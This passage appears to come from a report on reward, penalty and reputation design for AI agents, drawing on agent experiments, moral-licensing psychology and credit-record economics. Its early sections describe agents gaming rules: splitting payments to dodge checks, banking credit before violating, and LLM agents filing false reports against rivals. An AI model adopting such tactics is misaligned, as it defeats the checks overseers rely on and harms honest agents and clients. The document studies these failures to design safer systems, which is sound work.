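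Credit creates the same problem. If the payments agent earned a point for every step in which it didn't skip a check, it could wait for ten steps, send one unchecked payment and never run a check. The designer can instead give credit only for payments the agent checked, but then the agent could split one payment into ten and earn ten points by checking each one.

Penalizing violations instead of rewarding compliance stops an agent from earning reward by doing nothing, but the agent may still find a way around the rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls this *norm avoidance* and describes agents that deliberately trigger an exception to a rule. For example, if payments under $100 needed no check, an agent could split a large invoice into small payments to avoid the check. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the exception arises for reasons outside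 the agent's control, when the agent may be right to use it.

### Agents that report one another

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested credit for a particular kind of good conduct, the accurate reporting of other agents' violations. They ran language model agents in three simulated environments:

- **Social media.** Agents market products and compete for the votes of 64 simulated users. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
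- **Chatbots.** Agents answer the same request in pairs, and five simulated users vote for the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishing.** Agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish and can collapse if they take too many. The rules come from the United Nations' code for responsible fisheries.

In every environment, agents could report each other for breaking the rules. Once the system removed an agent, that agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15-round run.

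Half the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers made one kind of bad agent by finetuning (further training) a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They made three other kinds with prompts that told the agent to win at all costs, hinted at abusing the reports, or told it outright to use the reports as a weapon. Four kinds of bad agent in three environments make twelve settings.

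At first, the system removed any agent that another agent reported. The finetuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed many false reports against competitors, which nobody had trained them to do. As a result, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the same agents reported mostly real violations, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too. Agents with the "win at all costs" prompt were less discerning there, and their false reports got most of the agents removed within three rounds.

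Ye and Steinhardt compared this naive system with four others:

- **Checked.** A small language model checks each report, and the system removes the reported agent only if the model confirms the violation.
- **Backfire.** The system also removes the reporter if the model rejects the report.
- **RepVote.** Each agent has a reputation as a reporter. Reports add the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the model checks the accused only once that score reaches a threshold.
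- **EscRepVote.** This works like RepVote, but a reporter needs more valid reports to make up for each false report than for the one before.

The next table shows how well each system removed agents that broke the rules while sparing those that didn't. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. Each figure is an average over eight runs.

| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
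|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hinted at abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
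| Chatbots, hinted at abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hinted at abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents that filed false reports constantly, since each false report was a chance to remove one of them. But it also removed good agents for honest mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than chance. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve settings and never scored below 1.77. In eight settings it needed less computation than Checked to check reports, because it ignored reports from agents with poor reputations.

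The advantage of escalation over RepVote is less certain. EscRepVote scored higher in ten settings, but the scores vary a lot between runs. When Ye and Steinhardt ran the same version of EscRepVote again with only four runs per setting, its score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 against finetuned social media agents and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 against chatbots told to win. Many of the gaps in the table are no bigger than these differences. Fifteen rounds also gave the agents little time to build up credit, so the experiments test resistance to false reports better than resistance to banking.

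### The price of a false report

For banking, the formulas are more informative. After $v$ valid reports and $f$ false ones, an agent's reputation is

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+\phi(f)}$$

so it starts at 2/3. RepVote's updates are symmetric, with $\phi(f) = f$. Ye and Steinhardt also analyze a fixed factor of 3, with $\phi(f) = 3f$. In EscRepVote the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, which gives $\phi(f) = 3f(f+1)/2$.

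An agent that files ten valid reports and then three false ones has a reputation of 12/16 = 0.75 under symmetric updates, 12/22 = 0.55 under the fixed factor and 12/31 = 0.39 under escalation. Under RepVote, its reputation therefore stays above a newcomer's.

An agent with a reputation of at least 2/3 can trigger a check with a single report. To stay at that level, it needs at least $2\phi(f)$ valid reports. Ye and Steinhardt prove that an agent can file the most false reports by banking, which here means filing all its valid reports first.

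| Update rule | Valid reports needed for 3 false ones | Valid reports needed for 10 false ones | False reports affordable out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 6 | 20 | 333 |
| Fixed factor of 3 | 18 | 60 | 142 |
| Escalating | 36 | 330 | 17 |

With the first two rules, the number of valid reports needed to offset a false one never changes, so an agent can keep abusing the system indefinitely at a steady rate. Under escalation, the first false report takes 6 valid ones to offset, the tenth takes 60 and the hundredth would take 600, so an agent can't sustain any constant rate of abuse.

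Unfortunately, escalation also makes any constant rate of honest mistakes unsustainable. Suppose 5% of an honest agent's reports turn out to be false. Under the fixed factor, its reputation settles at 0.86. Under escalation, its reputation stays below 2/3 permanently from the seventh mistake on, after about 140 reports. With a 1% error rate, this happens after about 3,400 reports. The model that checks reports can also mistake true reports for false ones, which adds to an honest agent's count of false reports. Over time, escalation becomes more like a permanent record. An agent with ten false reports could in principle recover, but it would have to report 330 violations and might never see that many.

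This drawback is fairly small in Ye and Steinhardt's system, because a reporter with a poor reputation loses only influence. If the same formula decided whether an agent could keep its tools, every honest agent that ran long enough would lose them. One solution is to count only the last 100 reports. An agent could then file five false ones and stay above 2/3, but not six. Honest agents could recover, but dishonest ones could file five false reports in every 100 without losing their tools.

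Escalating penalties don't prevent saturation either. For the agent with ten valid reports, the third false report lowers its reputation by 0.16, but the tenth lowers it by only 0.01. Escalating penalties deter an agent that wants its reputation back, but not one that has given up on it, because it has little reputation left to lose.

### Moral licensing in people

People may treat their own good deeds as credit too. In what psychologists call *moral licensing*, someone who has behaved well then behaves worse than they otherwise would. In a 2001 experiment by Monin and Miller, people who had been given the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in a later hiring task.

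*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two explanations for why a good deed can lead to a bad one. According to the *moral credits* theory, a good deed improves people's view of themselves, which leaves room for a bad one. This is close to banking good behaviour. According to the *moral credentials* theory, a good deed changes how people interpret their next act, so they no longer see it as wrong or expect others to. A monitor that gives an agent with a good record the benefit of the doubt would have the same effect.

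The evidence for moral licensing has weakened. In 2015, *A meta analytic review of moral licensing* combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish positive results. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* corrected for this in two ways and got estimates of −0.05 and 0.18.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly been disappointing. A large project with many laboratories reproduced Monin and Miller's result, but with an effect size of 0.15 instead of 0.87. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes failed attempts to repeat a different experiment, in which people who wrote about their good qualities gave less to charity. One of these attempts had 940 participants. For *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues chose published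 studies at random and repeated them online with larger samples. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite effect, in which people who had behaved well continued to do so, and the rest showed no clear effect.

Licensing may depend on having an audience. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 115 experiments. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when others were watching the participants and −0.01 when nobody was. This could explain why the online replications failed. If it's right, people who behave badly after behaving well are mostly relying on others' good opinion of them, which is also what a public reputation score measures.

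How people think about a good deed may also affect what they do next. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) concludes that people tend to keep behaving well when they connect the deed with their values, and tend toward licensing, or allowing themselves to behave worse, when they think about it concretely. However, Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results and found that existing theories didn't explain the pattern well. Good deeds reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25.

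They also found that participants who had behaved badly then did more good, on average, than they otherwise would have, with an effect of 0.27, and showed no reliable tendency to continue behaving badly. This is some evidence against expecting people to give up on a rule after one lapse, as the dieters in the previous section did.

None of this matters much for an agent that maximizes reward. It will bank credit whenever that pays, even if people never do.

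### Caps, expiry and separate accounts

A designer who gives credit can limit how much an agent can hold or how long the credit lasts. The payments agent earns 1 point for each check it makes and loses 10 for each one it skips. The table shows how many checks it can skip without its score falling below zero.

| Rule for credit | Longest run of skips | Most skips in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90 | 90 |
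| Each skip costs 10 more than the last | 13 | 13 |
| Cap of 30 points | 3 | 90 |
| Points expire after 30 steps | 3 | 90 |
| Cap of 9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Credit loses a tenth of its value at each step | 0 | 0 |

A cap of 30 points prevents long runs of violations but doesn't reduce the total, because the agent can use its credit as it earns it. The cap rules out skips altogether only if it is lower than the number of points deducted for one skip. Fading credit also limits the score. If credit loses a tenth of its value at each step, the score approaches 10 but never reaches it.

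A low cap is hard on honest agents, though. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags the agent at 1% of steps, and each flag deducts 10 points. With a cap of 9, every false flag takes the score below zero, about once in 100 steps. With a cap of 30, a full score falls below zero only after four false flags in quick succession or a slightly longer cluster, which happens less than once in 100,000 steps. But unless the monitor improves, a cap that protects an honest agent from three false flags also allows three real skips.

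Expiry has one advantage over a cap, which is that credit earned by an old version of a model eventually disappears. Its drawback is that an agent with points about to expire has a reason to use them, like an agent with an unspent safety budget at the end of a run. Fading gives a weaker push of this kind because the credit never disappears all at once. (Some markets delete good records early for other reasons, which the next section covers.)

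The most thorough remedy is to keep credit and violations in separate accounts, so that good behaviour never cancels a violation. RepVote and EscRepVote partly do this. An agent's reputation as a reporter affects how much its reports count, but accurate reports don't protect it from removal if it posts misleading advertisements. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) treat each rule as a separate objective and choose the penalties so that an agent can't make up for breaking a more important rule by obeying less important ones.

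Even with separate accounts, the designer has to decide what an agent gets for its credit. Rewarding it with less monitoring lowers the expected penalty for violations. If a good record meant that only a quarter of skips were caught instead of all of them, even a permanent penalty of 1 per step would no longer deter the payments agent. Giving trusted agents the benefit of the doubt when evidence is weak has a similar effect.

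A safer reward is one that the agent loses if it commits a violation. Suppose the payments agent earns a bonus of 0.5 per step once it has made 100 checks in a row, and skipping a check resets the count to zero. An agent with the bonus loses 9.4 by skipping, nearly twice what it gains, so the credit deters violations instead of offsetting them. But for a new agent, the bonus is so far away that it's worth only about 0.06 today, so new agents and those that have just lost the bonus still need an ordinary penalty. An honest agent also loses the whole bonus if it is falsely flagged, so this reward works best where the monitor is accurate or the agent can appeal.

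## How long others should see a bad record

In the designs described so far, the designer sets the penalty, but when outsiders can read an agent's record, the penalty depends on their decisions. Clients pay an agent with a bad record less or refuse to hire it, so it loses income. A registry can decide what to show clients and for how long, but it usually can't tell them whom to hire. Clients have no reason to turn down a good deal just to punish an old violation, so they avoid an agent only if its record suggests that the next job will go badly.

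Economists have studied this problem in models of lending, online sales and trade between strangers. They reach different conclusions about which records to delete, mainly because they make different assumptions about why people misbehave and whether they change.

### A fresh start after a default

Elul and Gottardi (2014), in *Bankruptcy*, ask whether lenders should see old defaults. In their model, the borrowers are entrepreneurs who each need a loan for a new project every period. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed. Risky ones sometimes fail, and they fail more often if they don't make a costly effort. Lenders can't observe an entrepreneur's type or effort, only the credit history that a bureau gives them.

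Since only risky entrepreneurs fail, a single default shows that the borrower is risky. A lender would then have to charge an interest rate that covers the full risk, and at that rate the borrower would no longer find the effort worthwhile. Lenders foresee this and never lend to that borrower again, even though the law has cancelled the old debt.

If the bureau deletes the default, lenders can no longer tell the borrower apart from safe borrowers with the same history. Elul and Gottardi fit their model to data on young Americans with new credit cards, and estimate that 48% are safe and that the rest default 37% of the time. A lender who can't tell the two types apart breaks even by asking for 1.24 back on a loan of 1, but would need 1.59 from a borrower known to be risky. Effort becomes more attractive to the borrower because the lower rate leaves them more of the project's revenue and they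 again have a good reputation to lose.

The drawback is that a borrower who expects the bureau to delete a default has less reason to avoid one. The balance depends on the cost of effort:

- If effort is expensive, risky borrowers won't make it with or without a clean record. Deletion only gives them more money to waste, so the bureau should keep every default on file.
- If effort is cheap, deleting some defaults raises total output.
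- In between, deletion can help if most borrowers are safe, borrowers are patient and badly run projects don't lose much.

Deleting every default at once is best only in rather extreme cases, where effort is cheap and safe borrowers are common.

For simplicity, the model has the bureau delete each default immediately with a fixed probability. Elul and Gottardi argue that deletion after a fixed delay has much the same effect on incentives. At the payments agent's discount factor of 0.95, deleting every violation after 14 steps is like deleting about half of them immediately.

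The argument for deletion depends on some defaults being caused by bad luck. If effort guaranteed success, every default would be proof of misbehaviour, and Elul and Gottardi find that deletion would then never help. For AI agents, this supports deleting doubtful flags and honest mistakes more than deleting well-documented, deliberate violations.

Lenders also won't forget a bad record voluntarily, so someone else has to delete it. Each lender does better by using all the information available, even when the whole market is worse off because they all do.

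### When agents change

Elul and Gottardi assume that borrowers never change type. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models sellers who can switch at random between good and bad, for example when new managers take over. Buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but they leave honest feedback afterwards.

Suppose 40% of agents are good. A job costs 1 to do and is worth 2 to the client if the agent is good and nothing if it is bad. The average job is therefore worth 0.8, less than it costs, so clients hire only agents they have reason to think are better than average.

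If bad reviews stay visible forever, this market eventually collapses. Right after a bad review, clients know that the agent is bad. As time passes, its developer may have fixed it, so the probability that it is good rises again. After a time $\tau$ it is

$$\mu\,(1 - e^{-\phi\tau})$$

where $\mu$ is the share of good agents and $\phi$ is the rate at which agents change. This never exceeds $\mu$, here 40%, which is too low for anyone to hire the agent. The agent therefore can't get the job that would show it has improved. Sooner or later every good agent turns bad for a while and gets a bad review, so in the long run nobody hires anyone.

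Deleting bad reviews after a time prevents the collapse. Clients can't tell an agent whose bad review has expired from other agents without a visible one, so they judge the group by its average. Some of them end up with a bad agent, but their reviews help later clients. If clients could see the old review, each would avoid the agent and leave others to find out whether it had improved.

The table applies Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas to this example. Each agent gets one job offer a week on average. Its developer replaces the model every ten weeks on average, and each new version has a 40% chance of being good, whatever the old one was like. The registry does not show good reviews. The last column is the value of the work minus its cost, averaged over all agents.

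| Time a bad review stays visible | Agents that clients will hire | Jobs done well | Net value per agent per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 70% | 57% | 0.09 |
| 2 weeks | 59% | 65% | 0.18 |
| 7 weeks | 42% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 20 weeks | 27% | 87% | 0.20 |
| 1 year | 14% | 88% | 0.10 |
| 10 years | 1.6% | 88% | 0.01 |
| Forever | 0% | – | 0 |

The best length of time to show a bad review is just under seven weeks. At that point the agent has only a 20% chance of being good, so its next client will probably lose money, but the information from that job is worth the expected loss. If reviews expired after less than about half a week, so many bad agents would return that clients would stop hiring altogether.

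The best length of time to show a bad record also depends on how often agents change. It would be about five weeks if developers replaced their models every five weeks, and about ten weeks if they replaced them every twenty.

### Why good reviews can do harm

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that good reviews should disappear sooner than bad ones when average quality is low. If many good agents have recent good reviews, the agents without reviews are worse on average, and clients may stop hiring them. That would keep newcomers and improved agents out of the market.

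Suppose that bad reviews in the example last seven weeks. If good reviews stayed visible for much more than a week and a half, clients would refuse every agent without one. Good reviews have this strong effect because they lead to more work, which leads to more good reviews, so a good agent can stay out of the unreviewed group for much longer than any single review lasts. A bad review only keeps an agent out of work for a fixed time.

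Elul and Gottardi favour the opposite policy of deleting failures and keeping successes. In their model, hiding successes would do nothing for a borrower who has failed. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, keeping successes forever while deleting failures ends trade if average quality is low. A designer choosing between the two policies should ask whether clients would hire an agent with no record. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that a wide range of policies can sustain trade if clients would. Otherwise, a registry full of old positive reviews could shut out every newcomer.

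Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo are also more hopeful about who might delete records. A monopoly registry that earns a fee on each deal would choose the policy that maximizes the total gains from trade, because it can collect those gains through the fee. Competing registries might not, since each client would prefer the registry that showed the most.

The results still hold under several changes to the model, but for a narrower range of policies. For instance, a very patient agent that knows it has improved might do a job at a loss to earn a good review. In the example, bad reviews would have to expire within about three weeks to remove this temptation.

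### When clients can see that an exclusion is about to end

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's basic model leaves out incentives. Bhaskar and Thomas (2018), in *Community Enforcement of Trust*, study the reverse case, where borrowers differ only in what they have to lose. A borrower can repay or default, and bad luck sometimes forces a default. Lenders never meet the same borrower twice. They should shut out defaulters for a while, but each lender cares only about getting its own loan back.

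Bhaskar and Thomas prove that showing lenders exactly what each borrower did in the recent past makes lending impossible. To see why, suppose the payments agent earns 1 per step from its clients and loses this income while they refuse to hire it. Clients see the date of its last skipped check, and the registry deletes the violation after ten clean steps.

1. An agent with one step left has as much to lose as an agent with a clean record. If it behaves, its record will be clean at the next step, and if it skips a check, the ten steps start again.
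2. Clients can therefore trust it as much as a clean agent, so they hire it. The exclusion now lasts nine steps.
3. An agent with two steps left is now in the same position, so clients hire it too, and the exclusion shrinks to eight steps.
4. This continues until the exclusion lasts only five steps. The agent then loses 4.30 by skipping a check and gains 5, so even clean agents skip, and clients stop hiring anyone.

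A longer deletion period doesn't help, because the same argument can be repeated to shorten it one step at a time. (Some equilibria with lending remain, but they require lenders and borrowers to be exactly indifferent between their options, and they disappear once payoffs vary slightly at random.) A score that fades over time has the same problem if clients can tell from it when the violation happened.

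### Showing less

Bhaskar and Thomas propose showing lenders only whether a borrower has defaulted within the last $K$ periods. Lenders can then no longer pick out the borrowers whose exclusion is nearly over.

This works because of the saturation described earlier. Under a six-step flag that restarts with each violation, a flagged agent has less to lose than a clean one unless it has only one step left. If hired, it would therefore skip the check in five cases out of six. Saturation thus gives clients a selfish reason to avoid flagged agents, though it is a flaw when the designer wants those agents to behave.

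A client needs a strong enough reason to refuse flagged agents. In the next table, a job is worth 1 to the client if the agent runs the check. The last column shows how much the client must lose on a job without the check before refusing flagged agents.

| Length of the flag | Flagged agents that would behave if hired | Loss needed to keep clients away |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 1 in 6 | 0.20 |
| 12 steps | 5 in 12 | 0.71 |
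| 20 steps | 10 in 20 | 1.00 |
| 50 steps | 22 in 50 | 0.79 |
| 200 steps | 27 in 200 | 0.16 |

A moderately longer flag makes matters worse because clients are more tempted to hire flagged agents. Those near the end of their flag have more to lose, so more of them would behave. Only a very long flag reverses this, because most flagged agents then still have a long time left.

Bhaskar and Thomas give an example in which four periods of exclusion are enough to deter borrowers from defaulting, but lenders lose so little from a default that they would lend to flagged borrowers anyway. One solution is to keep the flag for 30 periods, but then only a quarter of borrowers have a clean record. A better solution is to keep the four-period flag and let lenders lend to flagged borrowers about 3% of the time. Most of those borrowers default again, which makes the flagged group riskier and deters other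 lenders. About 70% of borrowers then have a clean record.

They also find that a small application fee helps. A flagged borrower who means to default gains more from a loan than one who means to repay, so lenders can assume that any flagged applicant means to default.

Complete histories are another solution. If lenders can see everything a borrower has ever done, they can ignore a default on a loan made when the borrower should have been excluded. An excluded borrower then has nothing to lose by defaulting, no matter how much of the exclusion is left, so no lender will lend until it ends. For AI agents, this means that a permanent log can support a temporary penalty, provided that clients can process the whole log.

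The simplest solution is for the platform to block flagged agents itself instead of leaving the decision to clients. Microsoft's draft does this by revoking an agent's identity. No client can then undercut the penalty, and the platform can publish when the penalty ends.

### Longer memories and weaker reactions

Hiding the order of events becomes a problem when the record covers a long period. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) studies a patient seller who serves many customers in turn. Each customer sees how often the seller slacked off in the last $K$ sales, but not when. Some sellers always make an effort, and the rest do whatever is most profitable.

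With a longer record, more clients see each lapse, but each has less reason to react. Suppose the payments agent skips exactly one check in every $K$ jobs, and clients can see its last $K$ jobs. Each client then puts the chance of a skip in the next job at about $1/K$. If clients refuse any agent whose chance of a skip is above 20%, they will refuse this one when the record covers four jobs (25%), but not when it covers ten (10%). With a ten-job record, the agent can therefore skip every tenth check indefinitely, and clients will keep hiring it.

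Pei proves that if memory is shorter than a certain cutoff, the seller makes an effort almost all the time in every equilibrium. With longer memory, there are also equilibria in which the seller regularly slacks. The proof assumes that customers' trust lowers the seller's cost of effort, which may not be true of every job.

A designer who wants to keep a long record could show each client a short, recent count and save the rest for audits.

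### How many bad marks to tolerate

Agents also deal with one another, and either side can cheat. An agent that protects itself against a cheat may look like one too.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, model a large population whose members meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player's record shows only how many times that player has defected. Occasionally, a record counts a defection when the player cooperated. Players leave at random, and newcomers with clean records replace them.

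Players with fewer than $K$ recorded defections are in good standing, and those who reach $K$ are in bad standing permanently. When two players meet, they cooperate if both are in good standing. Otherwise, both defect.

In one example, a player has five encounters on average, the record wrongly lists 2% of cooperative acts as defections, and a single recorded defection is enough for bad standing. Errors alone would put about 7% of players in bad standing at any time, but the model's solution is about 75%. The share is higher because players in good standing defect when paired with someone in bad standing, and the record counts this as a defection like any other.

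If it takes two marks to put a player in bad standing, the share falls to about 1.5% or 35%, depending on how many players start in good standing. Requiring the second mark stops most of the chain reaction, at least if enough players start in good standing.

Too high a limit encourages deliberate defections, so the best limit allows little more than the errors a player is likely to accumulate in a lifetime.

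*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) finds a similar rule for players who see only a few random samples of a stranger's past. In the equilibrium for games like this one, everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate.

Counting marks doesn't work in every game. Let $g$ be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, and $l$ the loss from cooperating with a defector, where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Clark and colleagues show that, when players live long and errors are rare, rules with permanent bad standing support cooperation only if

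$$g < \frac{l}{1+l}$$

Even then, the share of players who cooperate can't exceed $l/(1+l)$. With $l = 2.5$ and $g = 0.5$, cooperation is possible, but nearly three players in ten are in permanent bad standing.

The difficulty arises because a defection adds the same mark whoever the partner was. A player will therefore cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones only if defecting saves more against a defector than it gains against a cooperator. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky add the partner's action to the record, so a player can defect against a defector without getting a mark. This makes cooperation possible in any prisoner's dilemma, again if players live long and errors are rare. Bad standing also no longer has to be permanent, since players can regain good standing after a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection.

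The same paper finds that a simple record is enough if players can refuse to deal. Refusing hurts a cheat, but nobody gains by refusing an honest partner, so the record doesn't need to count refusals as violations. Most AI agents could be given this option, so a registry should record declining a deal differently from breaking one.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's assumption that quality changes over time fits AI agents well, since developers update them often. But buyers in their model can't see when a seller changes, whereas a registry could list the version behind each review. Clients could then give less weight to reviews of old versions without anyone deleting them. Letting reviews expire by date would still be useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a new prompt or set of tools.

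Their sellers also change independently of one another, while thousands of agents may run on the same model. A review of one copy is then evidence about the others, and one update may change them all. Clients can learn about the new version from the copies that are hired first, so there is less need to hide the other copies' old reviews.

All these models assume many clients who rarely or never deal with the same agent twice. That assumption fits an open market but not a company with its own agents. The company benefits from whatever it learns by giving an agent another chance, so it has no reason to hide the record from itself.

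Errors in the record strengthen some of the arguments and weaken others. Clark and colleagues' model favors tolerance because records contain errors, and Elul and Gottardi's case for deletion depends on failures that aren't the borrower's fault. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, however, assume that all feedback is honest and accurate. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, bad agents filed false reports. If competitors post false reviews in the same way, a long exclusion mostly hurts good agents. The models also leave out violations that only the agent knows about, which a later section covers.

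The least certain assumption is that agents weigh future losses. Every model here except Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's basic one depends on it, and early experiments with language model agents give it little support. If an agent behaves the same way whether its record is clean or bad, coarse information won't keep clients away from flagged agents unless the flag also shows that those agents are worse. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's argument against permanent public records would still hold, because it concerns only what clients can learn.

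Deletion may also be hard to carry out. Elul and Gottardi assume that lenders have no source of information besides the bureau, but software clients can copy every record they read and keep it indefinitely. Records on a ledger that nobody can alter cannot be deleted at all. Agents may also interfere with their records, and *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) notes that this adds further constraints on incentives. In the extreme case where players can erase their own records, *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that no strict equilibrium supports cooperation. Changing identity, which a later section covers, is nearly equivalent to erasing a record.

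Even a simple flag can reveal more than the registry intends, because a client that checks the registry every minute will see when the flag appears and can work out when it will expire. This brings back the unravelling that the flag was supposed to prevent. A registry could make such tracking harder by answering only clients that are about to make a deal with the agent, or by charging a small fee for each query.

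## What happened when real records were deleted or kept

The models in the previous section differ on when to delete a bad record. Credit bureaus and licensing authorities have deleted records on millions of people, so the models can be compared with real evidence. Of the 113 countries that had credit bureaus in January 2007, over 90% limited how long a bureau could report bad information, according to the American Economic Association's *Are credit histories too revealing?* (2015). American bureaus must drop a bankruptcy after ten years and most other negative information after seven. Swedish bureaus must drop a missed payment after three.

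Deleting a record affects both the person it belonged to and people with clean records, because lenders can no longer tell them apart. It may also change how hard everyone tries to avoid a bad record. Most of the studies measure only one or two of these effects.

### People whose records were cleared

In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) followed Americans who had gone bankrupt about ten years earlier, as the bankruptcy flag disappeared from their credit reports. The law sets the date of deletion, so the timing doesn't depend on any change in the person's circumstances. Musto compared the change in people's credit scores over the year of deletion with the change in other years after a bankruptcy. The table ranks people by the share of the non-bankrupt population with a lower score.

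| Percentile before the flag disappeared | Extra rise in that year, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.4 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.1 |
| 20 to 30 | 3.2 |
| 30 to 40 | 10.0 |
| 40 to 50 | 19.3 |

The flag mattered most to people whose reports were otherwise good. Those with scores between the 33rd and 50th percentiles also gained about $1,800 in credit card limits within the year. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, because the rest of their reports still put lenders off.

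Among 96 people whom Musto could follow month by month, the rise in scores was gone within a year, and after 18 months their scores were lower than their original scores predicted. In a larger sample of 2,888, people whose flags had disappeared ended up with about $8,200 more debt than predicted and were more likely to be behind on a payment. Musto concludes that deletion led lenders to give them too much credit. However, the comparison group had no bankruptcies on file, so part of the gap may come from a lasting difference between the groups that wasn't reflected in the original scores.

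In Sweden, by contrast, Bos and Nakamura (2014) found in *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* that people applied for loans at nearly twice the previous rate once their last missed payment was off the record, and that their total credit also nearly doubled. Their credit scores were still much better two and a half years later. According to another version of the paper, fewer than 27% of them defaulted again within two years.

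The two countries deleted different kinds of records. An American bankruptcy usually follows serious financial trouble, while a Swedish record could result from an unpaid parking ticket or a forgotten bill of about $13. Bos and Nakamura suggest this as one reason the results differed. Another is that people with restored access to credit had a good score to protect, as Elul and Gottardi's model predicts.

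A bad credit record can also leave someone without a job. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, measured this using a change in when Swedish credit bureaus deleted missed payments. Until October 2003, the bureaus deleted a missed payment at the end of the third calendar year after it was recorded. From then on, they deleted it exactly three years after it was recorded. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 therefore had a bad record for three years and eight months, and someone who defaulted in February 2001 for exactly three years. For people who defaulted in October or November, the change made no difference.

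The researchers measured the employment gap between people who defaulted early in 2001 and people who defaulted late that year, and compared it with the same gap for 2000, before and after deletion. This removes differences between years and between seasons. Their sample was 15,232 past defaulters who had used pawnbrokers at some point, a poorer group than the general population.

Earlier deletion raised the chance of having a job by about 3 percentage points, from a base of 43%. Each extra year with a bad record reduced annual wages by about $1,000, or 7%, four times the reduction in credit. An earlier draft by Bos and colleagues found no detectable effect on people who had earned no wages in the previous three years. The sample excluded anyone who defaulted again within 20 months, so the results describe people who had already shown some sign of reform.

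Employers could see only that a person had missed at least one payment, while banks could see how many. After deletion, banks gave more credit only to people who had missed many payments, which suggests that they had never been very worried about people who had missed few. Employers hired more people from both groups. A coarse flag can help keep a penalty in force, as the previous section explained, but Bos and colleagues point out that this one had hurt the most creditworthy defaulters by grouping them with everyone else.

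*Bad Credit, No Problem?* compares two kinds of bankruptcy in the United States, one with a flag that lasts seven years and the other ten. Deleting the flag raised credit scores a lot but, as Bos and colleagues note, had no effect on employment for the average person.

### People with clean records

Chile carried out the largest deletion. In February 2012 a new law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of anyone whose unpaid debts totalled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) at the end of 2011. This cleared the records of 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans, but not unpaid department store cards or bounced cheques.

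Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) had access to the deleted records. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, they trained one statistical model to predict defaults with those records and another without them. The difference between the two predictions shows how much riskier or safer each borrower would look to a bank after the deletion. Predicted risk was higher without the records for 61% of borrowers.

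The researchers then compared borrowers who now looked riskier or safer with borrowers whose predicted risk hadn't changed. Before the law, borrowing in all three groups had moved in parallel.

| | Borrowers who looked safer | Borrowers who looked riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted risk | −29% | +22% |
| Average new borrowing in six months, before the change | 141,000 pesos | 215,000 pesos |
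| Change in borrowing | +11.7% | −6.4% |
| Change per person | about +16,500 pesos | about −13,800 pesos |

Each winner gained more than each loser lost, but judging by the figures, losers outnumbered winners by more than three to one. Total borrowing across the two groups therefore fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million in six months. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points from 26%, while rates on large loans didn't change.

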